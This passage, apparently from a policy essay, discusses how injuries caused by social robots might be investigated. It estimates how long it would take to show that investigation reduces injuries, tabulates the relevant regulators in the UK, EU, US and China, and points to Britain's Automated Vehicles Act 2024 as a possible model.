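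Even if every serious injury were counted, it would take years to show whether investigation helped. Suppose 28,000 robots seriously injure 2.8 people a year, or one per 10,000 robots, and investigation halves this to 1.4. Over *T* years without investigation and *T* years with it, the expected difference is 1.4*T* injuries, with a standard error of about √(4.2*T*). The expected difference reaches two standard errors only when *T* is about 8.6, so the two periods together would take roughly 17 years. Near misses are more common and would give an answer sooner if people recorded them consistently.

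### Who would investigate

Someone hurt by a social robot today would mostly deal with authorities that enforce workplace or product law:

| Place | Injury at work | Injury from a product at home | Independent safety investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Health and Safety Executive or local council | Local trading standards, Office for Product Safety and Standards | For air, rail and sea accidents, but apparently none for social robots |
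| EU | National labour inspectorates | National market surveillance authorities | National transport bodies, but apparently none for social robots |
| US | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Consumer Product Safety Commission | The NTSB, for transport |
| China | Local government and work-safety authorities | Market regulators | Apparently none for social robots |

These authorities can inspect a shop, order a recall or prosecute a company. But they mainly ask whether somebody broke a rule or sold a dangerous product, and a robot can fail a resident even when neither has happened.

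Self-driving cars are the exception, if they count as social robots. The NTSB could investigate the crash in Tempe because it happened on a road. If a delivery robot had knocked Elaine Herzberg down in a hospital corridor because of the same software error, the case would probably have gone to other authorities.

A national body couldn't investigate every incident. According to Winfield and colleagues, England's health service alone reports over 2 million safety incidents a year, and around 50,000 of them cause moderate to severe harm or death. A body investigating robot incidents would have to choose the few that might reveal a fault in many robots.

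Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a possible model for investigating social robot incidents. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risks, without establishing blame or liability. Parliament could give inspectors a similar role for robots that work indoors, but they would also need the power to obtain logs from makers, including those abroad.
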